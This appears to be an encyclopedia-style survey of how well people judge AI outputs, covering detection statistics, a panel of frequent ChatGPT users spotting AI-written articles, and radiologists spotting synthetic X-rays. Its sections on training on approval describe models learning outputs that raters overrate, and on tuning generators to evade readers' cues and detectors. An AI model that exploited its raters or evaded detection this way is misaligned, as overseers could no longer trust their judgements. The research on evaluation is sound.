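# Expert Judgement of AI Outputs and What Happens When the Generator Adapts

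## What expert judgement is asked to do, and how its reliability is measured

Expert judgement of AI outputs is the assessment of texts, images, answers, proofs or programs by people with relevant training or experience, who examine the item itself without using a mechanical test. For example, an editor may suspect that a chatbot wrote a submission, or a doctor may decide whether a patient could safely follow a chatbot's advice. AI companies also depend on this judgement because they use people's ratings to train their systems. Its reliability depends on both the judge's skill and the generator, which is the AI system that produced the output. When a generator changes, its outputs may no longer show the signs that the judge has learned to recognise.

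### Origin and quality

The editor is judging origin (whether a person or an AI system made something), while the doctor is judging quality (whether it is correct, safe or good). People and AI systems can both write accurate articles or nonsense, so a judge who concludes that a chatbot wrote something because it is wrong has confused quality with origin.

An origin judgement has a factual answer, even when no reader could work it out from the page, because each item was made in a definite way. The main complication is that some items are only partly AI-generated. In its 2024 report on synthetic content, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, discusses a picture from which someone has removed an object and let AI fill the gap. Most of the picture is still real, and people can disagree about whether the alteration is substantial. Test designers can avoid this difficulty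 by using only items that are entirely AI-generated or entirely free of AI, but their results then apply less well to writing that a person and a chatbot produced together.

Whether a reply is helpful or a story is good may have no single right answer, as a sum does. In that case there is no gold label, the answer that testers treat as true when they score judges. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that raters can reasonably disagree about the helpfulness of a long answer, or about the toxicity of a remark whose meaning depends on its cultural setting. Testers usually collect several ratings per item and merge them into one label. Where the disagreement is principled, an expert who scores badly against that label may only hold a minority view.

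### How a judging test works

A tester starts with items whose labels are known. For a test of origin, these are texts the tester had a model write and texts with a documented human author. For a test of quality, they are outputs the tester has already checked, some of them faulty. The tester then blinds the judges by removing whatever would reveal the label, which takes more than deleting names. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used the version of its test that displayed citations only for a secondary analysis, because a clinician might recognize a company's system from its choice and style of sources.

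Judges get tired and compare each item with the previous one, so testers randomise the order. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a balanced Latin square, a schedule that varies the order between judges so that no model always comes early or late. Participants first worked through five practice questions and saw some examples that had already been rated, so that they would start with a similar idea of what a rating of 2 or 4 meant.

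The answer format affects what we can learn from a judgement. In a forced choice, the judge must pick one option, such as "AI-made" or "human-made", or the better of two answers. On a rating scale, the judge gives each item a mark, often from 1 to 5. *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting* (2025) adopted forced choice after pilot participants had used the marks so differently that the raw numbers weren't meaningfully comparable. But forced choice yields a ranking, and the top item may still be poor. It also hides doubt. Guerdan and colleagues note that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to choose anyway, and the record looks the same as if the rater had been sure.

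The mix of items in a test also matters a great deal. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which asked reviewers to rate research ideas and guess their origin, split its 192 documents evenly between AI proposals and real papers so that nobody could do well by always guessing the more common label. An even split is a sensible way to measure skill, but it differs from the mix most reviewers receive in practice.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

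When a judge chooses between two verdicts on items of two kinds, there are four possible results. The upper half of the table covers origin, and the lower half covers quality.

| What the item is | Judge flags it | Judge lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | hit | miss |
| Human-made | false alarm | correct pass |
| Incorrect output | caught error | wrongful approval |
| Correct output | needless rejection | correct approval |

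The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of AI-made items, and the miss rate is 100% minus the hit rate. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of human-made items. A wrongful approval is an incorrect output that the judge accepts as correct, and the wrongful approval rate is the number of wrongful approvals divided by the number of incorrect outputs.

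A false alarm can do more harm than a miss, because it can damage the reputation of someone who wrote every word of an essay, while a miss may only let one more machine-written essay through. NIST reports that, for this reason, some studies of detectors (software that classifies items as human-made or AI-made) limit the false alarm rate to about 0.01% and then measure the hit rate.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, combines the results for AI-made and human-made items into one number, which can be very misleading. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 items, of which 100 are AI-made, and has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 15%. The editor correctly flags 75 of the 100 AI-made items but also flags 135 of the 900 that people wrote. The editor's accuracy is 84%, but calling every item human-made without reading it would score 90%. Only 75 of the editor's 210 flags are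 right, about 36%, so a writer whom the editor accuses of using AI is more likely innocent than not.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. Write $p$ for the share of items that are AI-made (the base rate), $h$ for the hit rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate. Then

$$P(\text{AI-made} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{h\,p}{h\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With the editor's numbers this is $0.075/(0.075+0.135)$, or 0.36. With the same skill, the editor would be right in 83% of flags if half the items were AI-made, and in about 5% if one in a hundred were. The hit rate and false alarm rate do not change, because each comes from only one class of item, a point that *Represented but misread* (2026) makes about its own unequal sample. A test with an even split can therefore measure $h$ and $f$, but it cannot supply the $p$ of the place where somebody will use the judge.

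A high hit rate can also be mere suspiciousness, since anyone can catch more AI-made items by flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart, written $d'$, from the readiness to raise a flag, written $c$. In the form that *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) uses,

$$d' = Z(h) - Z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(h) + Z(f)]$$

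where $Z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A $d'$ of zero means no ability to discriminate, and a negative $c$ means a leaning towards "AI-made". The editor above has a $d'$ of about 1.7. So does a judge with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 33%, who is quicker to accuse and no more perceptive.

### Agreement between judges

Where no gold label exists, or as an extra check where one does, researchers look at inter-rater agreement: how far different judges give the same verdict on the same item, beyond what chance would produce. The last part is necessary because two people who each say "normal" nine times in ten will agree most of the time without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, is

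$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out verdicts at random in his or her usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for worse.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians read the same 20 fetal heart-rate traces. One calls 6 abnormal and the other 9. They agree on 17 traces, 6 abnormal and 11 normal, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.85. By chance, both would say "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.52. Kappa is then 0.33/0.48, or 0.69, which means the two doctors disagree about 31% as often as they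 would by chance. For larger panels, the most common approach is to average over all pairs of judges.

That calculation does not take into account whether any of the babies was in distress. Two judges who both believe that tidy grammar is a sign of machine writing could read twenty careful human essays, flag the same ten, and reach a kappa of 1 with ten false alarms each. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022), participants identified the origin of online profiles with only 50 to 52% accuracy, yet agreed with one another slightly more than would be expected by chance (a kappa of 0.07), so they were making some of the same mistakes.

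### Cues, and why they expire

These shared mistakes come from shared cues. A cue is a feature of an output from which a judge infers something else. For example, a stock phrase may suggest that a chatbot wrote the text, and an exact dosage may suggest that the answer is competent. Not all cues are valid. Participants in the study by Jakesch and colleagues took both repetitive wording and grammatical errors as signs of AI. In the profiles the researchers collected, repetitive wording was more common in AI-generated text, but grammatical errors were more common in human writing.

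Even a valid cue is only a difference in how often a feature appears in AI and human texts. If a phrase occurs in 60% of a generator's texts and 10% of human ones, and one text in ten is AI-made, then by Bayes' rule a text with the phrase has a 40% chance of being AI-made. If the developer then releases a version that uses the phrase as often as people do, the phrase carries no information and the chance falls to 10%. A judge can't detect this change from the text itself, and one who never learns which texts were AI-made may keep flagging the phrase as confidently as before.

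Goodhart's law describes a closely related failure, in which a measure used as a target stops measuring well. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975. Writing about monetary policy, he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control.

Adaptation is any change in the generator, intended or not, that alters the cues judges rely on. It can result from general improvement, deliberate tuning, or training on the judges' approval.

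**General improvement** in models can remove the cues judges rely on, even when developers aren't trying to fool them. As models write more fluently and draw hands with the right number of fingers, cues that consisted of defects disappear. This is not strictly Goodhart's law, since nobody made the cue a target, but the judge is no better off than if someone had. NIST advises that tests of detectors include outputs from generators new to the detector. The same advice seems sound for testing people, whose experience may be with last year's models.

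In **deliberate tuning**, someone who wants outputs to pass fine-tunes the generator, which means training it further on chosen examples, or generates many candidates and keeps those most likely to fool a reader. Jakesch and colleagues tried this kind of selection, using a statistical model of their participants' earlier verdicts. New participants then took the selected AI profiles for human more often than profiles that people had written. Advice to judges can also help people trying to fool them. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) observes that guidelines for spotting fake reviews also show which patterns to avoid. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classes such cases as adversarial, because an agent with different goals causes the measure to fail.

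**Training on approval** may involve no wish to deceive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that those people, or a second model that predicts their ratings, score highly. The developer wants correct answers but can only reward answers that look correct to a rater. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $M$ is the measure (approval), $G$ is the goal (correctness) and $\varepsilon$ is the gap between them. Selecting for high $M$ selects partly for high $G$ and partly for high $\varepsilon$, which here means answers that raters overrate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing too hard on the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does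 harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of $\varepsilon$, roughly on how often an output can win approval far beyond its merit. The raters whose approval shaped the model are poorly placed to notice wrongful approval, which is the main error to watch for.

### Two alternatives to a reader's impression

Technical verification means checking an output by a procedure whose result does not depend on a reader's impression of it. Examples include running a program against tests and submitting a mathematical proof to software that checks every step. The nearest equivalent for origin is a digital signature. The signer computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A generator cannot pass any of these checks by writing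 more persuasively. However, each check settles a narrower question than the one people usually care about. A program can pass its tests and still fail on a case that nobody tested. NIST compares a signature to notarisation, since the signer vouches for the file's stated history, but that history may still be false, as when a camera signs an image that its built-in AI has modified. Most detectors are not technical verification in this sense, even though they are software, because they infer origin from statistical patterns, and a generator can adapt to those as it can to a reader's cues.

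Adversarial testing measures how well a check, whether a person or a program, performs against a generator that someone has changed to defeat it. An ordinary test uses a fixed set of items, so it measures performance against a generator that has not been adapted to defeat the check. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that runs in rounds. Some teams submit machine-written summaries, other teams submit detectors that score them alongside human ones, and both sides see the results and can revise their systems before the next round. NIST's *GenAI* text challenge for 2026 counts a generator as successful when a detector scores a random AI-made text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human one no more than half the time. Below half, the detector ranks the pair the wrong way round more often than not. A good result still depends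 on the opponent. NIST cautions that defences that held against one set of attacks have failed against others, and that mainstream tests often leave out known attacks.

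## News-style articles: five readers who use language models often

The participants tested by Jakesch and colleagues did little better than chance at judging whether a person or an AI had written online profiles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found five people who did far better with newspaper and magazine articles. The majority vote of the five was right on 299 of 300 articles. These readers were selected, though, and their individual scores varied considerably.

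### The articles and the readers

The researchers took 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. They had a language model write a counterpart to each article from its title, subtitle and approximate length, so that readers could not identify the AI articles by topic. Readers did not see the titles and did not know that the articles came in pairs. They read five batches of 60 articles, half written by humans and half by AI. They judged whether each article was human or AI-written, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision.

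OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second, and OpenAI's o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers, wrote those in the fourth. The third and fifth batches contained articles from GPT-4o and o1-pro that the researchers had altered to seem more human. The gold labels are good but imperfect, because nearly all the human articles date from after ChatGPT's release, and Russell and colleagues accept that some may contain AI edits.

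The study first hired five freelancers through Upwork. Four of them did about as well as chance on the first batch of 60 articles, with an average hit rate of 56.7% and a false alarm rate of about 52%, yet their confidence averaged 4.03 out of 5. The fifth, who used language models every day to edit AI-generated text, got 58 of the 60 right.

The researchers then looked for more people like the fifth. They recruited ten freelancers who had a professional background in writing or editing, used language models frequently and had edited their output. Each first judged five articles from the first batch that most of the original freelancers had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the batch, where the pass mark was 54 out of 60. Four passed and joined the original high scorer on the panel of "experts".

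These readers share a particular kind of experience. Three of the four freelancers who failed the screening did writing or editing work but had hardly used language models, if at all. The fourth used them daily, but worked in finance and did not use them for writing. So neither writing for a living nor heavy use of AI seems to be enough alone, though four people are very few to base that on. The paper's title is also stronger than the recruitment supports, since eleven people had the right background and only five made the panel. The five screening articles were unusually hard, so those who failed may still be decent judges, but nobody measured how well the typical frequent user does.

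### How the five did on articles they had not been selected on

The researchers kept only readers who scored at least 90% on the first batch, so the panel's score on that batch is a poor guide to its ability. The other four batches are a fair test because the researchers didn't use them to choose the panel. The table separates the first batch from the other four, using the rates that Russell and colleagues report for each batch.

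| | Hit rate, first 60 articles | False alarm rate, first 60 | Hit rate, other 240 | False alarm rate, other 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 96.7% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 7.5% |
| Reader 2 | 96.7% | 0% | 85.8% | 15.0% |
| Reader 3 | 86.7% | 6.7% | 52.5% | 0.8% |
| Reader 4 | 90.0% | 6.7% | 99.2% | 5.8% |
| Reader 5 | 93.3% | 0% | 93.3% | 1.7% |
| Average reader | 92.7% | 3.3% | 85.5% | 6.2% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 99.2% | 0% |

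The five readers' vote remains accurate on the new articles, with 239 of 240 correct, but the average reader's accuracy falls from about 95% to about 90%. Some of that drop is expected because the readers were picked for their high scores, and some of it comes from generators whose text is harder to detect, but the study's design doesn't let us measure how much each contributes.

The averages also hide one reader's sharp drop in accuracy. Reader 3 passed the screening with exactly 54 right and did very well on the second and third batches, but then caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the 30 altered ones. An editor who relied on Reader 3 alone would have mistaken most of o1-pro's articles for human writing.

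### The cues that helped and the cues that misled

The five readers cited vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations, usually pointing to words that language models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, originality in 24%, how the quotations sounded in 22%, clarity in 20% and formality in 12%. They thought AI articles were safe, humourless and explained too much, and that everyone quoted in them talked the same way.

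The four unsuccessful freelancers looked at some of the same features as the panel but misinterpreted them. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the panel knew which words to look for. They expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the reverse is true. Jakesch and colleagues' participants made the same mistake. The freelancers also attributed neutral prose to AI, even though half the articles came from newspapers, where neutral prose is normal.

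Reader 2 relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude, which tends to use different words from ChatGPT. On the Claude batch, this reader's hit rate fell to 80%, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 30%. Three other readers had also never used Claude, but each caught at least 29 of its 30 articles, so Reader 2's errors probably came from relying too much on one cue. Human writers also use "delve" and "crucial", and when readers mistook human articles for AI output, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary.

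Relying on formality misled Reader 3. GPT-4o and Claude wrote stiffly, so contractions and slang were decent evidence of a human author until o1-pro used both freely. Reader 3 had not mentioned formality in the second and third batches, but brought it up in two thirds of the explanations for the o1-pro batch, taking informality as a sign of a person. OpenAI presumably did not intend to mislead this reader, but the new model reversed the cue.

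The altered articles were a more deliberate test, because in the fifth batch the researchers altered the AI articles to target cues that these same readers had named. The vote was still right on all 60 articles, as it had been on the altered articles in the third batch. Confidence fell, with 15% of verdicts in the last batch receiving the lowest rating. Reader 1, who had flagged three human articles across the first four batches, flagged seven in the fifth. The alterations had apparently made this reader more suspicious of human articles too. The researchers did not fine-tune a model against the panel, which would have been a harder test.

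### The arithmetic of voting

Five imperfect readers can produce a nearly perfect vote because the majority only errs when at least three of them err on the same article. If each has a false alarm rate $f$, and their errors are independent, the vote's false alarm rate is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k} f^{k}(1-f)^{5-k}$$

The average reader's rate on the first batch was 3.3%. (One table in the paper gives 4.0%, but the individual rates average 3.3%.) The formula then gives 0.034%, or about one human article in 2,900. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, because there are ten ways to choose three readers out of five, and each trio errs together with probability 0.033³. However, the 3.3% comes from the batch used for selection. With the 6.2% from the other batches, the vote's rate rises to 0.21%, or about one in 470. That is six times as high, although the individual rate has not quite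 doubled.

The assumption that readers err independently is doubtful, because readers who use the same cue will tend to be wrong about the same articles. Suppose that one human article in 20 is full of the words people associate with AI, and that each reader flags such an article half the time. If each reader also flags 0.8% of the remaining human articles, the individual false alarm rate is about 3.3%. The vote would still flag half of the articles full of those words, which is 2.5% of all human articles, so adding four readers barely lowers the false alarm rate.

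The panel's errors were probably not as correlated as that, since a vote with a 2.5% false alarm rate would have only about a 2% chance of making no mistakes on 150 human articles. But at a 1% rate the chance would be 22%, so the study's results can't distinguish a rate of 0.03% from one of 1%. The difference matters where AI-made articles are scarce. If one article in ten is AI-made, then by Bayes' rule a flag from the vote would be right 99.7% of the time at the lower rate and about 92% of the time at the higher one. A flag from the average single reader, based on the rates for the 240 new articles, would be right about 61% of the time.

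The vote's only mistake was passing an o1-pro article about the search for a hidden planet in the outer solar system. The three readers who passed it were the ones who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure, and they found too little there to object to. One such miss would not be surprising even if errors were independent, because Reader 3 was passing nearly everything in that batch. Still, the readers' explanations suggest that they missed it because they relied on the same cues.

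Older evidence suggests the same thing, though less clearly. In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), players in a game had to spot the sentence where a machine took over from a human writer. The best tenth of players agreed with one another more than players in general did (0.40 against 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers suggest that good players made similar errors. But good players also agree whenever they are right, so shared errors cannot explain all of the higher agreement.

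The panel of five had some protection because its members looked for different things. Reader 1 noticed that AI articles kept quoting experts called Emily or Sarah. Readers 2 and 3 watched for overly correct grammar and examples in threes, Reader 4 for vague detail and a lack of purpose, and Reader 5 for unnatural quotations. Because of this variety, the majority vote still identified every AI article in the last batch despite Reader 3's mistakes, which meant that three of the other four readers had to flag each one. Five people trained on the same list of cues might each score better than these readers but still make a worse panel.

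A panel vote is also expensive. The researchers paid each reader about $2.80 per article, or $14 for all five, and each reader managed 8 to 12 articles an hour.

### A larger study with a much lower score

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) found much lower accuracy in *TURING*, presented at a conference on language resources in May. They asked 214 participants to judge texts from a pool of 500 in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. After discarding low-quality responses, they had 7,943 verdicts, about 37 per participant. Accuracy was about 59%, and participants leaned slightly towards calling texts human. Structured, factual formats were easier to judge than more complex genres. Two automated tools got 88% of the texts right.

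The 99.7% accuracy in recognising AI writing is for the five-reader panel's vote, whereas the 59% is for single verdicts. A like-for-like comparison is between 59% and about 90%, the average panel member's accuracy on new articles.

Voting among the less accurate readers would not close the gap either, because a vote can only build on skill they already have. If five people who are each right 59% of the time vote independently, the majority is right about 67% of the time. Reaching 99% would take roughly 160 of them, and the calculation would fail well before that point because they would share some mistakes.

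Most of the remaining difference probably comes from who the judges were. Kalashnikova and colleagues discarded poor-quality responses but were measuring people in general. Russell and colleagues were looking for the upper limit and dropped anyone who fell short of it. The four unsuccessful freelancers' low scores are fairly consistent with the larger study.

Other professionals who work with language have not done much better. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, asked 69 translators to judge three short stories in Italian, two of them by ChatGPT. The average result was inconclusive, though 16.2% of the translators told the stories apart. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones, and another in which 45 psychologists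 and psychotherapists could not tell a chatbot's advice from an expert's. Their knowledge of translation, economics or therapy doesn't include how a language model writes.

Someone who edits AI drafts every week knows where each draft came from and so sees a long series of labelled examples, which may well be how the five learned. Most readers rarely find out whether they guessed correctly. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who learned the answer after each verdict became more accurate and better at judging their own certainty. Participants who got no feedback made most of their errors when they felt surest. A lack of feedback could explain why Kalashnikova and colleagues found almost no improvement with practice, an effect of 0.1 to 0.2%.

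In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 people could not distinguish machine-written from human-written news, but that those who reported more familiarity with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). About 98% of the items were machine-written, so the correlation may reflect suspiciousness more than skill.

Accuracy depends on the text as well as the judge. The five read polished American journalism of several hundred words, which gives a reader many clues. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 researchers and practitioners who work with language models, each in their native language. Their average accuracy across nine languages was 87.6%, close to that of the five, but it was 99.8% for English peer reviews, 80.3% for Vietnamese news, and about 50% for both Vietnamese Wikipedia text and Arabic tweets.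 So people with relevant experience can still do no better than chance when the text is short or belongs to a genre that is common in models' training data.

Most of those tests also showed a human text and a machine text side by side and asked which was which, which is easier than judging one text alone. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, an unbiased judge who is right 80% of the time on single texts should be right about 88% of the time on pairs. The five readers saw their articles one at a time and in random order, so their 90% is, if anything, the more impressive figure.

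### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all the ones the panel read, and there appears to be no published repeat with models from 2026. Some readers may do worse on newer models, since one of the five was useless at detecting o1-pro's articles. But the other four each caught at least 27 of its 30 articles without having seen its writing before, so expert readers may still be able to detect newer models.

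The closest thing to an update is a small test by Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*. One reader judged 120 introductions to linguistics papers without knowing which came from the published papers and which were written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The reader got 108 right, mistaking six human introductions for generated ones and six generated ones for human. The reader relied almost entirely on the order of the argument, which varied less in the generated introductions. This is a deeper cue than a favourite word and may last longer, but one reader and one genre provide limited evidence.

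Untrained readers still struggle to recognize AI writing. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, participants who gave a definite answer judged AI-altered posts to be AI about half the time and human posts to be AI a quarter of the time. Asking the model not to sound like AI did not make the posts harder to spot.

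In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer returned to the subject with other researchers, this time using AI models as the judges. They found that the best current models, given one text and a simple prompt, recognise AI writing as well as specialised detectors do. In 2025, prompted models had done worse than both the human panel and the best detector. One of the new judges, Claude Opus 5.5, could also name the company behind 98% of the texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The writing of current models therefore still has regularities that a judge can find, although some may be too faint for a human reader to notice.

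## Medical scans: radiologists and synthetic images

The readers who recognised AI-written articles had spent a lot of time editing AI text. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, also know their material very well, but almost every image they learned from was real. In tests published by two research groups in 2026, radiologists told real images from synthetic ones about three times in four, and those with long careers did no better than newcomers.

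### Seventeen radiologists, before and after a warning

Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, tested 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, made 77 of the synthetic images, which showed chests, spines, hands and other body parts. RoentGen, a specialised model, made the other 55, all chest X-rays. Stanford researchers developed RoentGen to turn medical descriptions into realistic X-rays because data on rare diseases are scarce, according to Stanford Medicine's *Using generative AI to create synthetic data* (2025).

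Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints the study's abstract, which describes three phases. In the first, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays, half of them made by GPT-4o, and gave diagnoses without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, seven of the 17 said that some images were AI-made. The researchers then revealed the purpose and had the radiologists label X-rays from the same set as real or synthetic. In the last phase, the radiologists did the same with RoentGen's images and 55 real chest X-rays.

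After the warning, accuracy averaged 75% on the GPT-4o set (95% confidence interval 68 to 81%) and 70% on the RoentGen set (62 to 78%), a difference that could be due to chance. Individual accuracy ranged from 58% to 92% on the GPT-4o set and from 62% to 78% on the RoentGen set, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a statement from the radiological society that publishes the journal.

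Four multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, did the same task. On the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o got 85% right, OpenAI's GPT-5 83%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. On the RoentGen set, their scores ranged from 52% to 89%. Hall (2026) points out in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* that GPT-4o dropped to 75.5% on this set. It may therefore have had an advantage with its own images. Newer models have since replaced all four.

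### What the 41% measures

Seven of the 17 radiologists, or 41%, became suspicious before the warning, but some summaries have misreported this figure. AI or Not, a company that sells detection software, wrote that radiologists had identified only 41% of the fake X-rays at first, and about 75% after the warning. A radiologist who became suspicious after seeing a few odd hands would count fully towards the 41%, even if dozens of other fakes had looked fine. The 75% is the share of correct verdicts on individual X-rays, including real ones. We can't subtract the 41% from the 75% to find out how much the warning helped, because the radiologists only labelled individual images after hearing it.

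The 41% is also imprecise, since a 95% confidence interval for seven out of 17 runs from about 22% to 64%. The result is still worrying, because half of the X-rays were fake and ten of the 17 radiologists did not mention it even when the researchers asked if they had noticed anything unusual. In a hospital, a fake might be one image among thousands, and nobody would ask the radiologist whether anything seemed unusual.

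A warning may improve radiologists' ability to tell synthetic images from real ones ($d'$) by drawing their attention to details they normally ignore, such as image grain, or it may just make them more willing to flag images as synthetic ($c$). Hall quotes Tordjman as writing that one in five AI-generated X-rays went undetected. If that refers to the GPT-4o set, the hit rate was about 80%. An overall accuracy of 75% then implies that the radiologists also flagged about 30% of the real X-rays, which is more false alarms than a hospital could handle for long.

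Knowing that some scans are fake doesn't make everyone suspicious, however. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists had to sort real MRI scans from synthetic ones and called most of them real. They flagged about 19% of the synthetic images and 17% of the real ones as fake, so their flags were almost useless for telling real from synthetic. Yet the neuroradiologists agreed closely with each other (an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

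### Years of practice and familiarity with the image

*Real or not real?* (Cronshaw and Williams, 2026) had many more judges but far fewer images. In an online survey, 182 radiologists judged 20 AI-made scans and 10 real ones. According to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, on 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan. Nearly all of these showed normal anatomy.

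The radiologists recognised 75.0% of the AI-made images and 83.4% of the real ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. On a scale of 1 to 5, their confidence averaged 3.50 for the AI-made images and 3.56 for the real ones. They correctly classified 91% of X-rays, 88% of ultrasound images, 77% of MRI scans and 70% of CT scans.

I would be wary of reading much into the ranking of scan types.

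The 30 images covered four types, so there were only a handful of each. The three most convincing fakes were all head CTs, and only 24% of the radiologists recognised the most convincing one as fake. AuntMinnie reports that the differences were statistically insignificant but gives a p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant unless the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons.

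Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI made a measurable difference. Radiologists did slightly better with images from their own subspecialty, judging 80.7% correctly compared with 76.9% of other images. Tordjman and colleagues also found no correlation between accuracy and experience, which ranged from 0 to 40 years, but musculoskeletal radiologists, who specialise in bones and joints, did significantly better than the rest. Many of GPT-4o's fakes showed bones, and the bones often looked wrong. However, the group of 17 readers can't have included many of these specialists.

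Having seen a great many real images of one kind seems to help radiologists spot synthetic ones. Years of practice are a poor measure of that experience, since a chest specialist may have worked for 30 years and rarely looked at a knee MRI.

### Finding disease and finding forgery

Radiologists look for departures from normal anatomy, such as a shadow on a lung or a break in the outline of a bone. Many signs of forgery, such as an unusually straight spine, don't indicate a medical problem, so radiologists have little reason to examine them. Grain can also be a sign of forgery, but doctors learn to ignore it because it varies with the machine and the exposure.

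Radiologists also often learn from an operation or a later scan whether a diagnosis was right, but hardly any have ever learned that an X-ray they read was fake. A convincing fake of a collapsed lung shows a collapsed lung, so a radiologist who reports one has read the image correctly but is wrong about the patient.

A small study of skin images gives some support to this distinction. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists looked for one AI-made picture of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches on the skin, among three real ones. Residents, who are still training as specialists, found it more often than senior dermatologists did, but with only one fake picture tested, the ranking may not hold for others. Once the researchers revealed the answer, the experts could name specific biological errors in the fake, so they evidently had the knowledge to catch it but had not used it.

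### Cues that a later generator could lose

Tordjman said that fake X-rays often look "too perfect". The most common cue was overly smooth bone with an outer layer of uniform thickness, followed by uniform grain and then slightly unnatural soft tissue. Hall reports these as 47%, 35% and 30% of "cases", but they are probably percentages of readers, since they closely match eight, six and five of the 17 readers. Generators don't inherently have to produce any of these flaws.

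| Cue | How it could disappear |
|---|---|
| Overly smooth bones | A model that learns from more real X-rays, at higher resolution, can reproduce the fine texture of bone. |
| Uniform grain | Real grain varies with how much tissue the X-rays pass through. A forger can keep the grain of a real scan or add some with ordinary software. |
| Unnatural soft tissue | Better training would help here too, and a generator that edits a real scan can leave most of the tissue alone. |
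| Symmetrical lungs and straight spines | A user can ask for a slight curve, or for a patient who stood at an angle. |
| Very regular blood vessels | An edited scan can inherit the vessels of a real patient. |
| Clean fractures on one side of the bone | Pictures of real fractures can show the model how bone breaks. |

According to Hall, the researchers accept that updates may remove these flaws. Something similar has already happened with images of the bowel. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists recognised nearly every image from CycleGAN, an older type of generator, as AI-generated, but mistook more than three quarters of those from a diffusion model for real or altered photographs. Their level of experience made little difference.

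Tordjman and colleagues have published their images with quizzes so that doctors can practise. A study of intelligence analysts shows that short training courses can help. But someone could use the published images to tune a generator to avoid the flaws that doctors learn to spot.

### Newer generators and edited scans

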